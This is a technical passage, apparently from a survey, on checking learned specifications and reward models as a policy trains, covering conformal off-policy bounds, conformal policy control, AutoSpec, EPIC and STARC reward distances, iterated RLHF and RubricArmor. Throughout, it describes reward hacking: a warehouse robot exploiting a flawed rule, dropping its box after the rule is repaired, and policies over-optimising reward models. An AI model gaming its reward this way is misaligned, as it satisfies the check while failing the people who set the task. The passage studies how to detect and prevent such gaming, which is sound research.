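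Most work on conformal off-policy prediction forecasts a new policy's return instead of a verdict. For the warehouse, the return could be the manager's numerical mark for each rollout. Foffano and colleagues tested their method on a simulated inventory problem, where an agent chooses how many items to order each day. The old policy acted at random 40% of the time, and the new ones did so between 15% and 65% of the time. Earlier conformal intervals were centred on the old policy's return and had to widen on both sides to cover the new policy's return. Their method calibrates the upper and lower ends separately, which let the interval shift and made it shorter.

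With 20 decisions, the older conformal method kept its 90% coverage for every new policy by using wide intervals. The new versions achieved better coverage with shorter intervals. A bootstrap method without a conformal guarantee lost coverage as the difference between the policies grew. With 40 decisions, it kept 90% coverage only when the policies were nearly the same. By the calculation above, the largest policy change in this test has an average squared trajectory weight of about 56 after 20 decisions and 3,200 after 40, before any averaging over rollouts with the same reward.

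*Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (Zhang, Shi and Luo, 2022) avoids weighting the scores. It uses a pseudo policy to select a subsample of the old data that resembles data from the new policy, then applies ordinary conformal prediction. The simplest way to select such a subsample is to keep each rollout with probability w/M, where w is the rollout's weight and M is the largest possible weight. This keeps about one rollout in M. With M = 4.87, about 205 of 1,000 judgments remain. In the 100-step example, M is about 580 million. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) extends prediction intervals to tasks that never end, using a learned model of the return and a correction for policy shift.

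### When the verdicts influence the new policy

So far the trained policy has been fixed independently of the verdicts used to test it. In practice, engineers save many versions of a policy during training and use the verdicts to choose one. Suppose they have 20 versions, each with a false acceptance rate of 5%, and estimate each rate from a separate set of 76 verdicts. The lowest of the 20 estimates will average about 1%. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but choosing the lowest favors estimates that are too low by chance.

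Reweighting one set of verdicts for all 20 versions weakens this effect because the estimates move together, but a worse effect is that a search for the lowest estimated risk then favours versions whose behaviour the base policy almost never shows. The estimates for those versions usually omit the errors in that behaviour, as with the one-in-a-million fault. Prinster and colleagues warn against estimating every candidate's risk and deploying the most aggressive one that still looks safe, because selection favours underestimates.

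The general problem, called feedback covariate shift, is that the new distribution of rollouts depends on the data the engineers want to reweight. Fannjiang and colleagues formalized it in 2022 for the design of biological molecules. The proof of weighted conformal prediction swaps the new rollout with a calibration rollout and assumes that the trained policy stays the same. This assumption fails if the verdicts helped to train or choose the policy, because the swap would have led to a different policy.

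The simplest protection is to hold one set of verdicts out of refinement, training and version selection, and to use it once. Teams that want to use the same verdicts to decide how far the policy may move can use conformal policy control or its successors.

### Conformal policy control

Prinster and colleagues start with a safe reference policy, which is any policy whose expected loss is at or below the limit α. Suppose the loss again counts false acceptances and the limit is 2%. The base robot qualifies because its rate is 1%. The trained robot's rate is 4.9%, so it doesn't qualify, but the engineers don't know that yet.

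The second ingredient is a range of policies between the two. For a cap c, the constrained policy gives each rollout a probability proportional to

min(π(τ), c × π₀(τ)).

A large cap c leaves the trained policy unchanged. As c falls, it first limits the rollouts whose probability training raised most. Once c is low enough to limit every rollout, each has c times its base probability, and rescaling gives back the base policy.

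The engineers then raise the cap from its lowest value in small steps. At each step they recalculate the weights wᵢ of the judged rollouts for that constrained policy, and check whether

(w₁L₁ + … + wₙLₙ + w_max × B) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + w_max) ≤ α.

Here B is the largest possible loss and w_max the largest weight that the next rollout could have. The extra term assumes the worst about that rollout, just as the added 1 does in conformal risk control. The search stops at the first failure and returns the last cap that passed. With 1,000 judged rollouts of the base policy, of which 200 are accepted and 10 of those wrongly, the search runs as follows:

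| Cap | Rule accepts | True false acceptance rate | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.033 (base policy) | 20% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 0.05 | 28% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.075 | 36% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| 4.87 (trained policy) | 97% | 4.9% | 5.3% |

The engineers would deploy the policy with a cap of about 0.075. The capped policy succeeds almost twice as often as the base robot but far less often than the trained one. The cap can't do better here because training boosted good and bad accepted rollouts equally. If training had boosted one bad route far more than the good ones, the cap would cut that route first and lower the success rate less.

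The guarantee is that the expected loss of the deployed policy is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε.

The stability term ε measures the average proportional change in the chosen cap when one calibration case replaces another. If ε is 1%, the guarantee for the robot is just under 3% instead of 2%. One more false acceptance among the 1,000 verdicts would lower the cap from 0.075 to 0.066, while most other replacements would barely change it. The corresponding theorem for thresholds needs a limit on how fast the loss changes, which depends on the unknown environment. Here the loss stays fixed and only the policy changes, so the engineers can verify the smoothness themselves and ensure it by capping the ratio.

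The exact weights have to account for every order in which past policies could have produced the data, which is impossible to compute after a few rounds. Prinster and colleagues replace the past policies with a single mixture and estimate w_max from samples, but the theorem doesn't cover either approximation. The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets and contexts, and it no longer applies if the contexts change, for example when the warehouse opens new docks.

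The researchers also tested the method on active learning, in which a program chooses the data points it will learn from, using datasets on a robot arm, aircraft wing noise and healthcare use. The program was more likely to choose points where its predictions were uncertain, and the researchers defined a constraint that such points tended to violate. The method kept violations at the 20% limit while prediction error fell, sometimes to a lower level than without the constraint.

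In another experiment, a language model with 14 million parameters designed sequences of 32 symbols for an artificial test function that imitates the design of biological molecules. Over several rounds, the model learned from its own scored samples. Without a limit on the violation rate, over 80% of its sequences soon violated the constraints. Limits somewhat above 60% gave slightly better final designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. Both results show that the mechanism works when a program can check every violation. However, the limits were far looser than 2%, and no human verdicts were used.

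The constrained policy is harder to run on a robot than on a text model. A text model can write a complete answer, and a random test based on the probability ratio then determines whether to keep it or try again. A robot can't drive the whole route and then undo it. The engineers could cap the ratio at every step, but the product over 100 steps could still be enormous. They could also choose at random between the base and trained policies at the start of each trip. The general version of the theorem allows this if the probabilities change smoothly enough, which they do while the trained policy is used for no more than half of the trips. But choosing this way doesn't cap the weight of a whole rollout, and for long trajectories the w_max term would rule out almost any use of the trained policy.

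### A bound that holds with high probability

Guo and colleagues address two of these weaknesses, the crude approximation of the weights and the guarantee that holds only on average. They start from the exact permutation weights. Suppose n rollouts came from a known sequence of policies, the last of which is the candidate policy. Each possible order of the rollouts has a score, which is the product of the probabilities that each policy gives to the rollout in its place. The weight of rollout i is the total score of the orders that put i last, divided by the total score of all orders. If every earlier rollout came from one fixed policy, this weight is the ordinary importance weight divided by the sum of the importance weights, so the warehouse engineers would need only that simpler formula in their first round.

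Twenty rollouts can be ordered in 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. Guo and colleagues put the probabilities in a table with a row for each policy and a column for each rollout. The Sinkhorn algorithm then rescales the rows and columns in turn until each sums to 1, and the last row gives approximate weights. For example, if the base policy is equally likely to produce rollouts A and B, and the candidate is four times as likely to produce A as B, the exact weight of A is 80%, but the rescaled table gives 67%. The error shrinks when there are many rollouts and none dominates, and the researchers found only small errors in their tests.

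They also prove that an upper bound on their estimate's variance is no larger than a similar bound for ordinary importance weighting. This doesn't establish that the variance itself is lower, although it was lower in their breast cancer experiment.

To choose among candidates, the engineers need to account for the largest amount by which any candidate's estimated risk falls short of its true risk. If they knew a margin that this shortfall exceeds with probability at most δ, they could add it to every estimate and keep the candidates that remain below α. All of these would be safe with probability at least 1 − δ, so the engineers could pick any of them for any reason.

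A Gaussian multiplier bootstrap estimates the margin, because ordinary resampling would lose the order in which verdicts shaped later policies. For each candidate, rollout i contributes pᵢ × (Lᵢ − estimated risk) to the error. In each repetition, the program draws a standard normal random number for each rollout and uses the same numbers for all candidates. It multiplies each contribution by its rollout's number, adds up the results for each candidate, and records the largest total. After many repetitions, it sets the margin to the value that a share δ of the recorded totals exceeds.

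The risk of choosing an unsafe policy is guaranteed to approach δ or less as the number of rounds grows, but the guarantee doesn't cover any particular number of rounds. The bootstrap has the most trouble when errors are rare, as the normal intervals did in ordinary model checking. With a single candidate and 76 equally weighted verdicts, none of them a false acceptance, the bootstrap puts the 95% upper limit on the rate of false acceptances at about 3.4%, while the exact binomial limit is 3.9%.

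Guo and colleagues tested the method on breast cancer diagnosis, investment selection and a safety quiz for language models, and it kept the risk below the target at least as often as required. In a fourth test, on medical answers, Learn Then Test also met its target but was much more cautious. Verdicts did not affect the policy in the quiz or the medical test, and every task consisted of single decisions. The theory requires a fixed, finite list of candidates, policies that stabilize over time, and a minimum probability for every action. If a whole rollout of 100 two-way choices counts as one action, that minimum can't exceed 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which makes the variance bound useless. Guo and colleagues list safe exploration in reinforcement learning as future work.

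### Refitting the specification with the same weights

The same weights can change the specification instead of testing it. Ackermann and colleagues do this for reward models trained on pairs of answers. Their method, off-policy corrected reward modelling, multiplies each pair's training error by

[π(preferred answer)/π₀(preferred answer)] × [π(other answer)/π₀(other answer)],

so the reward model fits best where the current policy now writes. It uses the old labels and needs no new ones. The probability that a person prefers one of two given answers doesn't depend on who wrote them, so it cancels like the environment's transitions.

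In principle, the engineers should refit the reward model after every policy update. Ackermann and colleagues instead train the policy on 100,000 samples, refit the reward model, and continue training, for two or three stages in total. At each stage, they also reset the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one.

Each judged pair contains two rollouts, so length affects its weight twice. If the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.05 per step, it reaches 131.5 for a 100-step rollout and 131.5², or about 17,300, for a pair of them. At that level, 10,000 judged pairs have an effective sample size of less than one. The paper's error bound also grows in proportion to the largest weight, so if that weight is ten times as large, keeping the same bound requires about 100 times as many labels.

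In a toy task with a single two-dimensional action, the raw weights worked well. For language models, the researchers flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001. That step alone turns a weight of a million into 1.014, so almost all pairs count nearly equally. Even so, on a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model, the corrected method's summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for standard PPO, averaged over three runs. A larger reward model judged these comparisons, and GPT-4.1 nano judged a further test, so it is unknown whether people would agree.

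It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the weights. In a single-run comparison, PPO won 59.6% of the time and the full three-stage method won 71.7%. Resetting the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model achieved about two thirds of that improvement, with a win rate of 67.5%.

Refitting the warehouse rule with weights would make a mistake on a heavily weighted rollout count for more in the search. But the refined rule makes no mistakes on its 40 fitting examples, so its weighted error is zero whatever the weights are, as is that of every other formula that matches all 40. Reweighting can change which formula is chosen only when every candidate makes some mistakes. If none of the 40 rollouts shows a wide box over the line, no set of weights will lead the search to a rule that accounts for the edge of the box.

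## Which guarantees hold for every policy, or for every policy near the old one?

The estimates so far describe a distribution of rollouts, so they may no longer hold once training changes that distribution. A statement about every possible trajectory still holds after training. For example, if every trajectory that satisfies one formula also satisfies another, this is true of rollouts from any policy.

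AutoSpec, the program by Ambadkar and colleagues, gives a guarantee of this kind. When training fails, it replaces the formula with a stricter one.

### How AutoSpec narrows a formula

AutoSpec takes tasks written in SpectRL, a small language for instructions such as "reach the aisle, then reach the shelf, and stay out of the zone throughout". It represents each task as a graph. Each node is a region of the environment, and each edge is the subtask of getting from one region to the next without leaving a set of safe states. A learning algorithm trains a separate policy for each edge. If an edge's policy succeeds less often than a chosen threshold, AutoSpec collects rollouts and tries up to four changes, retraining after each one. It keeps the first change that raises the success rate above the threshold.

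- SeqRefine shrinks the target region to the part that rollouts reached, and removes the area around the last few states of failed rollouts from the safe region.
- AddRefine inserts a waypoint around the midpoints of successful rollouts, which splits one hard task into two easier ones.
- PastRefine shrinks the region where the edge begins, using a plane that separates successful starting states from failed ones.
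- OrRefine adds a detour through another region that already leads to the target.

The proof covers these changes one at a time. SeqRefine and PastRefine replace regions with parts of themselves, so a trajectory that meets the new requirements also meets the old ones. AddRefine adds a stop but keeps the old safe region for both halves of the route. OrRefine adds a detour, but both halves of it must stay inside the original edge's safe region, so a trajectory that takes it still travels safely from the original start to the original target.

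Ambadkar and colleagues tested each change on a fault it was meant to fix, in a simulated building with nine rooms. Shrinking a goal region that included a blocked room raised the success rate from 15% to 85%. Adding a waypoint to a long route raised it from 20% to 90%. Removing bad starting states raised it from 40% to 80%, but part of that gain may come from no longer testing the hardest starts. For example, a warehouse robot that has to leave from a bad dock would still fail there.

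In a building with 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised the success rate of a learning algorithm called DiRL from almost zero to about 60%. It could not help another algorithm, LSTS, which spread its exploration so thinly that it never completed some edges, leaving AutoSpec no successful rollouts from which to build a refinement. These success rates measure how often a policy satisfied a formula, and the experiments did not test whether the formula described what a person wanted.

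### What a stricter formula does to the error rates

Because the stricter formula accepts only trajectories that the old one accepts, two inequalities hold under every policy:

false acceptance rate of the stricter formula ≤ false acceptance rate of the old one,

false rejection rate of the stricter formula ≥ false rejection rate of the old one.

If the old formula accepts no trajectory that the manager would reject, then neither does the stricter one, and this holds for every policy. But the engineers can't establish this condition from a sample of verdicts, and their rule doesn't meet it.

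Suppose they run AutoSpec on the rule that matched the manager's 40 verdicts. The rule accepts rollouts in which a wide box hangs over the zone, so AutoSpec counts them as successes and has no reason to exclude them. It could even exclude most of the others. If a partly trained robot usually succeeds by driving along the edge of the zone, AddRefine will put its waypoint there, and the new formula will reject good rollouts that take another aisle. Suppose it accepts 5% of the base policy's rollouts, including all of the wrong ones:

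| Share of base-policy rollouts | Before AutoSpec | After AutoSpec |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 20% | 5% |
| Wrongly accepted | 1% | 1% |
| Wrongly rejected | 1% | 16% |
| Disagreement rate | 2% | 17% |
| Wrong share of accepted rollouts | 5% | 20% |

The theorem still holds, since the false acceptance rate has not risen. Now suppose that training makes all accepted rollouts more likely by the same factor, until the robot always satisfies its formula. The false acceptance rate will then be 20% with the stricter formula and 5% with the old one. This doesn't contradict the first inequality, which compares two formulas under the same policy, because training on a different formula produces a different policy.

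### Bounds from a model of the environment

Training changes the robot's choices but not the warehouse's transition probabilities. These probabilities, which cancel out of importance weights, can therefore support a bound that covers every policy. Ashok et al. and Kueffner et al. estimate the transition probabilities from simulated runs, then calculate the highest probability that any policy could have of reaching a chosen set of target states.

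Let V(s) be this highest probability when starting from state s. It equals 1 in a target state, and in any other state

V(s) = the maximum over actions a of [the sum over next states s′ of P(s′|s, a) × V(s′)].

The engineers don't know P exactly, but they can put a confidence interval around each transition probability. To get an upper limit on V, the program repeats the calculation with the values inside the intervals that make the target easiest to reach. If every interval contains the true value, which happens with a chosen probability such as 95%, the limit holds for every policy at once, including those the engineers choose after seeing the data, because a policy selects actions but doesn't change the transition probabilities. Kueffner and colleagues use confidence sequences as the intervals, so the program can keep collecting data until the limit is precise enough.

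For the warehouse, the target could be any state in which the rule has wrongly accepted a rollout. If the robot chooses its own boxes, the limit is close to 100%, which is useless. If the order system assigns them, the engineers can estimate the share of wide boxes from its records. With 50 wide boxes in 1,000 logged orders, the 95% upper limit on that share is 6.3%. If overhanging boxes are the only cause of false acceptances, no policy can have a false acceptance rate above 6.3%, and the manager can establish this without watching the trained robot.

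The weak point of both methods is that they take the target states as given, so the calculation leaves out any fault that nobody has labelled. If the robot's own sensors can detect an overhanging box, the engineers would do better to add that condition to the rule. The bound is more useful when they can identify the fault in a simulator or delivery records but not during training.

Kueffner and colleagues point out that the data also can't rule out a transition that has never occurred, because its probability might be tiny. Users therefore have to know which transitions are possible, or assume a minimum probability for each possible one. If the minimum is 1%, an action tried 459 times has less than a 1% chance of missing any particular possible outcome. The basic methods also need a finite number of states, so the engineers would have to divide the warehouse floor into cells. Ashok and colleagues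 extend their method to games in which a second player chooses some of the actions. This player could represent forklift drivers who react to the robot.

### Distances between reward functions

For specifications that return scores, researchers have looked for a distance between reward functions that bounds how much harm training on the wrong one can do. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) explain in *STARC* why the obvious tests are inadequate. Checking the reward function on a held-out test set doesn't account for policy shift. Training a policy on the reward function and measuring the policy's true reward takes a lot of resources, and a poor result could come from either the reward function or the learning algorithm.

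Subtracting one reward function from the other doesn't work either, because rewards can change without changing the ranking of policies. Doubling every reward does this, and so does potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state. If Φ measures closeness to the shelf, for example, the robot gets extra reward for approaching the shelf and loses reward for moving away.

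EPIC, a distance introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), removes these harmless differences. It first replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + the average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the states S and S′ and the action A are random draws from fixed distributions. This cancels any potential shaping. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions and converts it to a distance:

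√((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance runs from 0 to 1, and a correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1. The purpose of the adjustment is that two reward functions with different numbers can have a distance of zero (*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, 2025).

The 2020 paper proves that EPIC limits the regret of optimal policies, meaning the true reward they lose by optimizing the wrong function. In its experiments, a learned reward's distance from the true one also predicted how well the trained policies performed, even in new environments. But EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so it includes moves that no robot could make, such as from the dock to the shelf in one step. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC therefore evaluates learned reward functions outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate.

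STARC distances use the environment's real transition probabilities. They remove shaping and any differences that average out over the possible next states, rescale both reward functions to the same size, and then measure how far apart they are. Write J₁ and J₂ for a policy's expected return under the reward functions R₁ and R₂. If policy π₂ does at least as well as π₁ under R₂, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × d(R₁, R₂) × (highest possible J₁ − lowest possible J₁),

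where d is the STARC distance and U is a constant. The inequality covers every pair of policies, so further training can't break it. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the worst-case regret, and show that EPIC gives neither bound for regret as they define it. In a version of STARC scaled from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 means that the two functions rank policies in roughly opposite order. Almost all reward functions lie close to 0.5, according to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), so a distance of 0.4 is not a sign of good agreement.

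Even a small distance can allow a serious failure. Suppose the robot makes a single choice among 10,000 routes. The rule gives a reward of 1 to 100 of them, and the manager approves of 99 of those and no others. With all routes weighted equally, both EPIC and the scaled version of STARC put the two reward functions about 0.05 apart. But a robot that always takes the one rewarded route the manager doesn't approve of gets the maximum reward under the rule and none under the manager's reward function. The bound still holds because U must be about 20 or more in this environment, but with U that large, it permits the largest possible loss.

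The engineers would also need the manager's true reward for every transition, and she has never written it down. They could fit a stand-in reward to her verdicts and measure the rule's distance from that. These distances satisfy the triangle inequality, so

d(rule, intent) ≤ d(rule, stand-in) + d(stand-in, intent).

The engineers can calculate only the first term on the right. If the rule and the stand-in both leave out the edge of the box, that term could be zero while the other is large. The distances are therefore better suited to tasks with a known true reward, such as the control problems that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used to test reward repair. These distances also compare rewards one step at a time, so for a temporal formula the engineers have to add memory to the state, such as whether the robot has ever entered the zone.

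### Margins that allow for a policy change

A guarantee can be more precise if it only has to cover policies close to the old one. Robot-planning researchers have developed such guarantees for machines that affect the people or vehicles around them. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a car near a pedestrian. The car predicts the pedestrian's path and keeps a safety margin in case the prediction is wrong. The nonconformity score of a run is the greatest distance between the predicted and actual positions. Ordinary conformal prediction would set the margin from scores on earlier runs, but a new margin makes the car drive differently, which may change how the pedestrian walks.

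Their solution relies on a sensitivity assumption. Imagine running the old policy π and the new policy π′ under identical chance events, such as the same starting positions and the same intentions of the pedestrian. The assumption is that the score s can't rise by more than a known multiple of the policy change:

s(π′) ≤ s(π) + β‖π′ − π‖,

where ‖π′ − π‖ is the largest difference between the two policies' control inputs at any step. The engineers choose a threshold q that at least 90% of the old policy's scores stay below. Whenever the old score is at most q, the new score is at most q + β‖π′ − π‖. The enlarged margin therefore covers at least 90% of the new policy's runs, even though none of those runs has taken place.

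The threshold q is estimated from a finite sample, so it has to be set somewhat above the sample quantile. For 90% coverage with 95% confidence, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues take the 939th smallest of 1,000 scores instead of the 900th. Their formula would need about 15,000 runs for 99% coverage. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) chooses the rank with the exact binomial distribution, which reduces this to 299 runs, the same number as the test for a disagreement rate under 1%.

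There is still a circular problem, because the new policy depends on the new margin and the margin depends on how much the policy changes. Suppose that changing the margin by one metre can change the score by at most κ metres. If the threshold q is below the current margin r, the smallest safe new margin is

(q + κr) / (1 + κ).

In a simulation with six small drones, one of them controlled by the method, the first margin was 8 m, q was about 1.31 m and κ was 0.6. The formula gives a new margin of 3.82 m. Reducing the margin by 4.18 m could raise the score by up to 2.51 m, and adding that to q gives 3.82 m, which equals the new margin. After four more rounds of flying and recalibrating, the margin was about 1 m.

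In the simulation with the pedestrian, the method kept coverage at the 90% target. A version that recalibrated after every update but made no allowance for the policy change had almost no coverage in the early rounds, then recovered once the policy settled. Low coverage means the pedestrian often left the predicted area, which doesn't necessarily lead to a collision. In the drone test, no method had any collisions, probably because the other drones had learned to keep out of the way.

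Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, also recalibrate after each update, but make no allowance for the next change. They prove that the process converges to a stable policy if the change in behaviour shrinks by a fixed factor each round. Their safety guarantee applies only to the policy at the end of this process.

The allowance is necessary even in simple systems. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a point on a line must stay at or above zero. The controller's model has the steering reversed. The old policy always steers in the direction that the model predicts is dangerous, so the point actually moves away from zero and every run is safe. The engineers measure the model's error on these runs and add a conformal margin to the controller to make it safer. The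 new controller then steers the other way and, for some settings, takes the point below zero on every run.

The sensitivity β is hard to determine. The 2026 paper derives a value from limits on how sharply the environment and the controller respond to small changes, but this value grows exponentially with the length of a run. If a deviation can grow by 5% per step, a 1 cm difference at the start can become 1.3 m after 100 steps. The paper allows engineers to estimate β from data instead, though this somewhat reduces confidence. Cherenson and Panagou require a valid β before each update, and their program returns to a cautious initial margin if no new margin it finds satisfies the conditions.

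### Can human verdicts change gradually?

The warehouse engineers may not be able to apply the same bound to the manager's verdicts. The natural score is 1 if the rule and the manager disagree on a rollout and 0 if they agree. The manager may approve when a box stops just short of the line and reject when it hangs 1 cm over. The score then jumps from 0 to 1 after an arbitrarily small change in the robot's path, so no finite β works.

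The rule's margin doesn't have this problem. If a new policy shifts the robot's centre by at most 1 cm at every step, the robot's smallest distance from the zone changes by at most 1 cm. The engineers can therefore use the conformal bound to predict how the rule will score nearby policies, but this doesn't show whether the manager will agree with those scores. They could ask her for a numerical mark and use the gap between her mark and the rule's as the score. This only helps if her marks also change gradually, which they won't if she gives zero to any run with a box over the line.

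Counting near misses can also bound the disagreement rate after a policy update. Suppose the update moves the robot and its box by at most 10 cm at any step of any rollout, when both policies face the same chance events. A new rollout can then be a disagreement only if the old one was within 10 cm of a disagreement. If this is true of 5% of the base policy's rollouts, including the 2% that are already disagreements, the new disagreement rate is at most 5%. To estimate that 5%, the manager would have to judge many small variations of each rollout, and she could still miss one that she would judge differently. She could instead state how close to the line a box may come, but then the engineers could add her answer to the rule.

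Many updates also move some rollouts by a large amount. Suppose training changes the probability of choosing one aisle from 50% to 51%. With the same chance events, 99% of rollouts stay in the same aisle, but 1% move by several metres. A limit on the largest movement is useless here, but the total variation bound limits the rise in the disagreement rate to one percentage point. Together, the two ideas give a bound of 5% + t on the new disagreement rate if all but a share t of the rollouts move by at most 10 cm.

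For the fully trained robot, even this combined limit is too weak. The rule accepts 97% of its rollouts, up from 20% before training, so at least 77% of rollouts must change from rejected to accepted. In most of the rejected rollouts, the robot got lost, hit something or cut through the zone, and few were within 10 cm of success. If all the rollouts that changed moved further than that, the limit is at least 82%. The engineers could train in small steps and recalibrate after each one, as the planning methods do. But with 1,000 runs per update, as in the pedestrian simulation, the manager would spend about two working days judging rollouts after every step.

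## How should human judgments be renewed as the policy trains, and how far can they be trusted?

The engineers can ask the manager for new verdicts instead of predicting the trained robot's error rate from old ones. They freeze the policy and the rule, run the robot again, and have the manager judge a random sample of the new rollouts. Because these rollouts come from the trained policy, the exact binomial bound applies without importance weights or any limit on how far the policy has moved.

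The robot trained with a penalty of β = 0.2 has a true disagreement rate of 4.9%. If the manager judges 300 of its rollouts and disagrees with the rule on 15, the engineers can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 7.6%.

She should judge without seeing the rule's verdict, which could sway her towards agreeing with it. The engineers should also hide which policy produced each rollout and mix in some from the base policy. If she now disagrees with the rule on 6% of the base policy's rollouts, up from 2%, her standard has probably changed, and training didn't cause every new disagreement.

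The bound applies to one policy and one rule. It stops applying when training resumes, because the next policy may produce different rollouts. It also stops applying if the engineers amend the rule to remove the 15 disagreements, because the 300 verdicts then become fitting examples.

### Judging, refining and retraining

If the rule fails this audit, the engineers can refine it with the new verdicts, train against the new version and ask the manager to judge the resulting policy. Training makes accepted rollouts more common, so she should spend most of her time on those. The engineers then have to weight her verdicts by how often each kind of rollout occurs. Suppose they show her 160 accepted and 40 rejected rollouts of the base policy. On average, she will reject 8 of the accepted ones and approve 0.5 of the rejected ones. That is 8.5 disagreements in 200, or about 4.3%. But only 20% of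 the base policy's rollouts are accepted and 80% are rejected, so the correct estimate is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1.25% = 2%.

She still needs to judge some rejected rollouts to find false rejections. After training, judging them may not be enough, because the robot may have almost stopped swerving around falling pallets. The engineers could drop pallets in front of the robot to see whether it still avoids them.

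Checks at intermediate policies can catch a growing error early. In one version of the example, forklifts block an aisle half the time, while a bad route along the edge of the zone always earns the reward. Suppose the engineers lower the penalty in stages. At each stage, the manager judges 60 accepted rollouts, and they stop if she rejects 7 or more:

| Penalty β | Rule accepts | Wrong share of accepted rollouts | Chance of stopping |
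|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20% | 5% | 3% |
| 1 | 27% | 8% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 12.5% | 64% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 39% | over 99.9% |

These checks can warn of error but can't guarantee that it stays small, since it can still grow between checks. But each check takes only an hour, and the checks will often stop training well before the robot takes the bad route on a large share of its trips.

Suppose the alarm goes off, and every rejected rollout shows a wide box hanging over the line. The engineers change the rule so that neither the robot nor the box it is carrying may enter the zone. They check the new rule against all the earlier verdicts, so that the repair doesn't let the robot ram the shelf again, and then retrain. The robot can now satisfy the rule by dropping its wide box near the dock, taking the short route along the line and parking neatly. Dropping the box gained the robot nothing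 under the old rule, so the repair created this incentive. The manager will notice at the next audit, and the engineers can add that the robot must still be carrying the box when it stops.

### Whether the loop settles

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studies a similar loop for language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on people's preferences, then uses that model to train a policy. In the iterated version, people judge the new policy's answers and the cycle repeats.

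The experiment used a policy with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 or 160 million. A fixed reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human judges, and its score counted as the true one. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the large model labelled them, and the researchers trained a new reward model and optimized a policy against it.

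In the first round, the true score collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive true score at similar distances. But improvements became small after about three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four.

Reward models trained on the labels from all rounds gave the best results. Part of that advantage may come from having more labels. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 instructions did much better than in the first round, so fresh labels helped even when their number stayed the same.

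Restarting from the original policy in each round was the most reliable choice. When the researchers continued from the previous round's policy, it often couldn't recover from earlier over-optimization, and its average true score did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. The warehouse engineers may therefore get better results by retraining the base robot with the repaired rule than by continuing to train a robot that has already learned to use the bad route.

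Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe a way such a loop can fail, which they call alignment collapse. Training moves the policy towards outputs with high scores, including some that the reward model overrates. New labels can correct those scores, but by then the policy may have moved to other outputs that the labels don't cover.

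Whether this happened in their small simulations depended on the reward model and the samples kept to train it. In one simulation, the true reward was a sharp peak in a ten-dimensional space. A reward model with two layers of 32 units, trained on the 50 most recent samples, left the policy far from the peak. Widening the layers to 256 units largely solved the problem. Keeping the whole history of samples also brought the policy close to the peak, but increasing the number kept from 1 to 500 did not reliably help.

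A temporal-logic vocabulary that lacks a necessary term is like a reward model that is too small. If the formula can refer only to the robot's centre, it cannot express where the box is, however many rounds are run.

Gauthier and colleagues also propose a correction to the policy's objective. Ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed, although the policy's outputs will become its next training data. Let r be an output's score and U its true value. In the simplest version, the correction adds a multiple of

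−(r − U) × ‖∇r‖²

to the score, where the last factor measures how strongly the output's score would respond to retraining on that output. Overrated outputs therefore lose some of their reward. Since nobody knows U, a practical version estimates the error from how much the score changed in the last update. If retraining has just lowered the score, the output was probably overrated.

In a test with a 1-billion-parameter language model, a judge model compared the practical version's answers with those from ordinary iterated training. It preferred the practical version's answers on 242 questions and the ordinary answers on 201, with 374 ties. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single training run and a language model supplied the preferences. A version that used those preferences directly to compute the correction won by a wider margin, 440 to 256, but in a real project it would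 require human labels for every candidate answer.

### Searching for faults before and during training

The engineers can look for the rule's faults before training begins. RubricArmor, a method from *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tests a rubric before any policy trains on it. One language model writes an answer that is meant to satisfy every criterion while doing the task badly. For example, a rubric that checks only for the name would miss the error in an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia.

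An attack counts as successful if a verifier gives the answer full marks and a separate judge confirms that the defect substantially lowers its quality. Another model then revises the rubric. The program keeps the revision if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer agrees that the valid requirements are intact. It runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision.

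On nine sets of paired answers, RubricArmor's rubrics ranked 77.1% of pairs correctly on average, compared with 74.0% for the best existing method and 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the question. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacking model described possible defects instead of writing an actual answer, so concrete counterexamples seem to matter.

Training on the improved rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three policies, although some leads were small. On one benchmark, a 4-billion-parameter model won 42.4% of comparisons after training with RubricArmor and 42.2% with the next best method. Language models judged both the defects and the final answers, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a judge's mistakes can introduce errors into the rubric.

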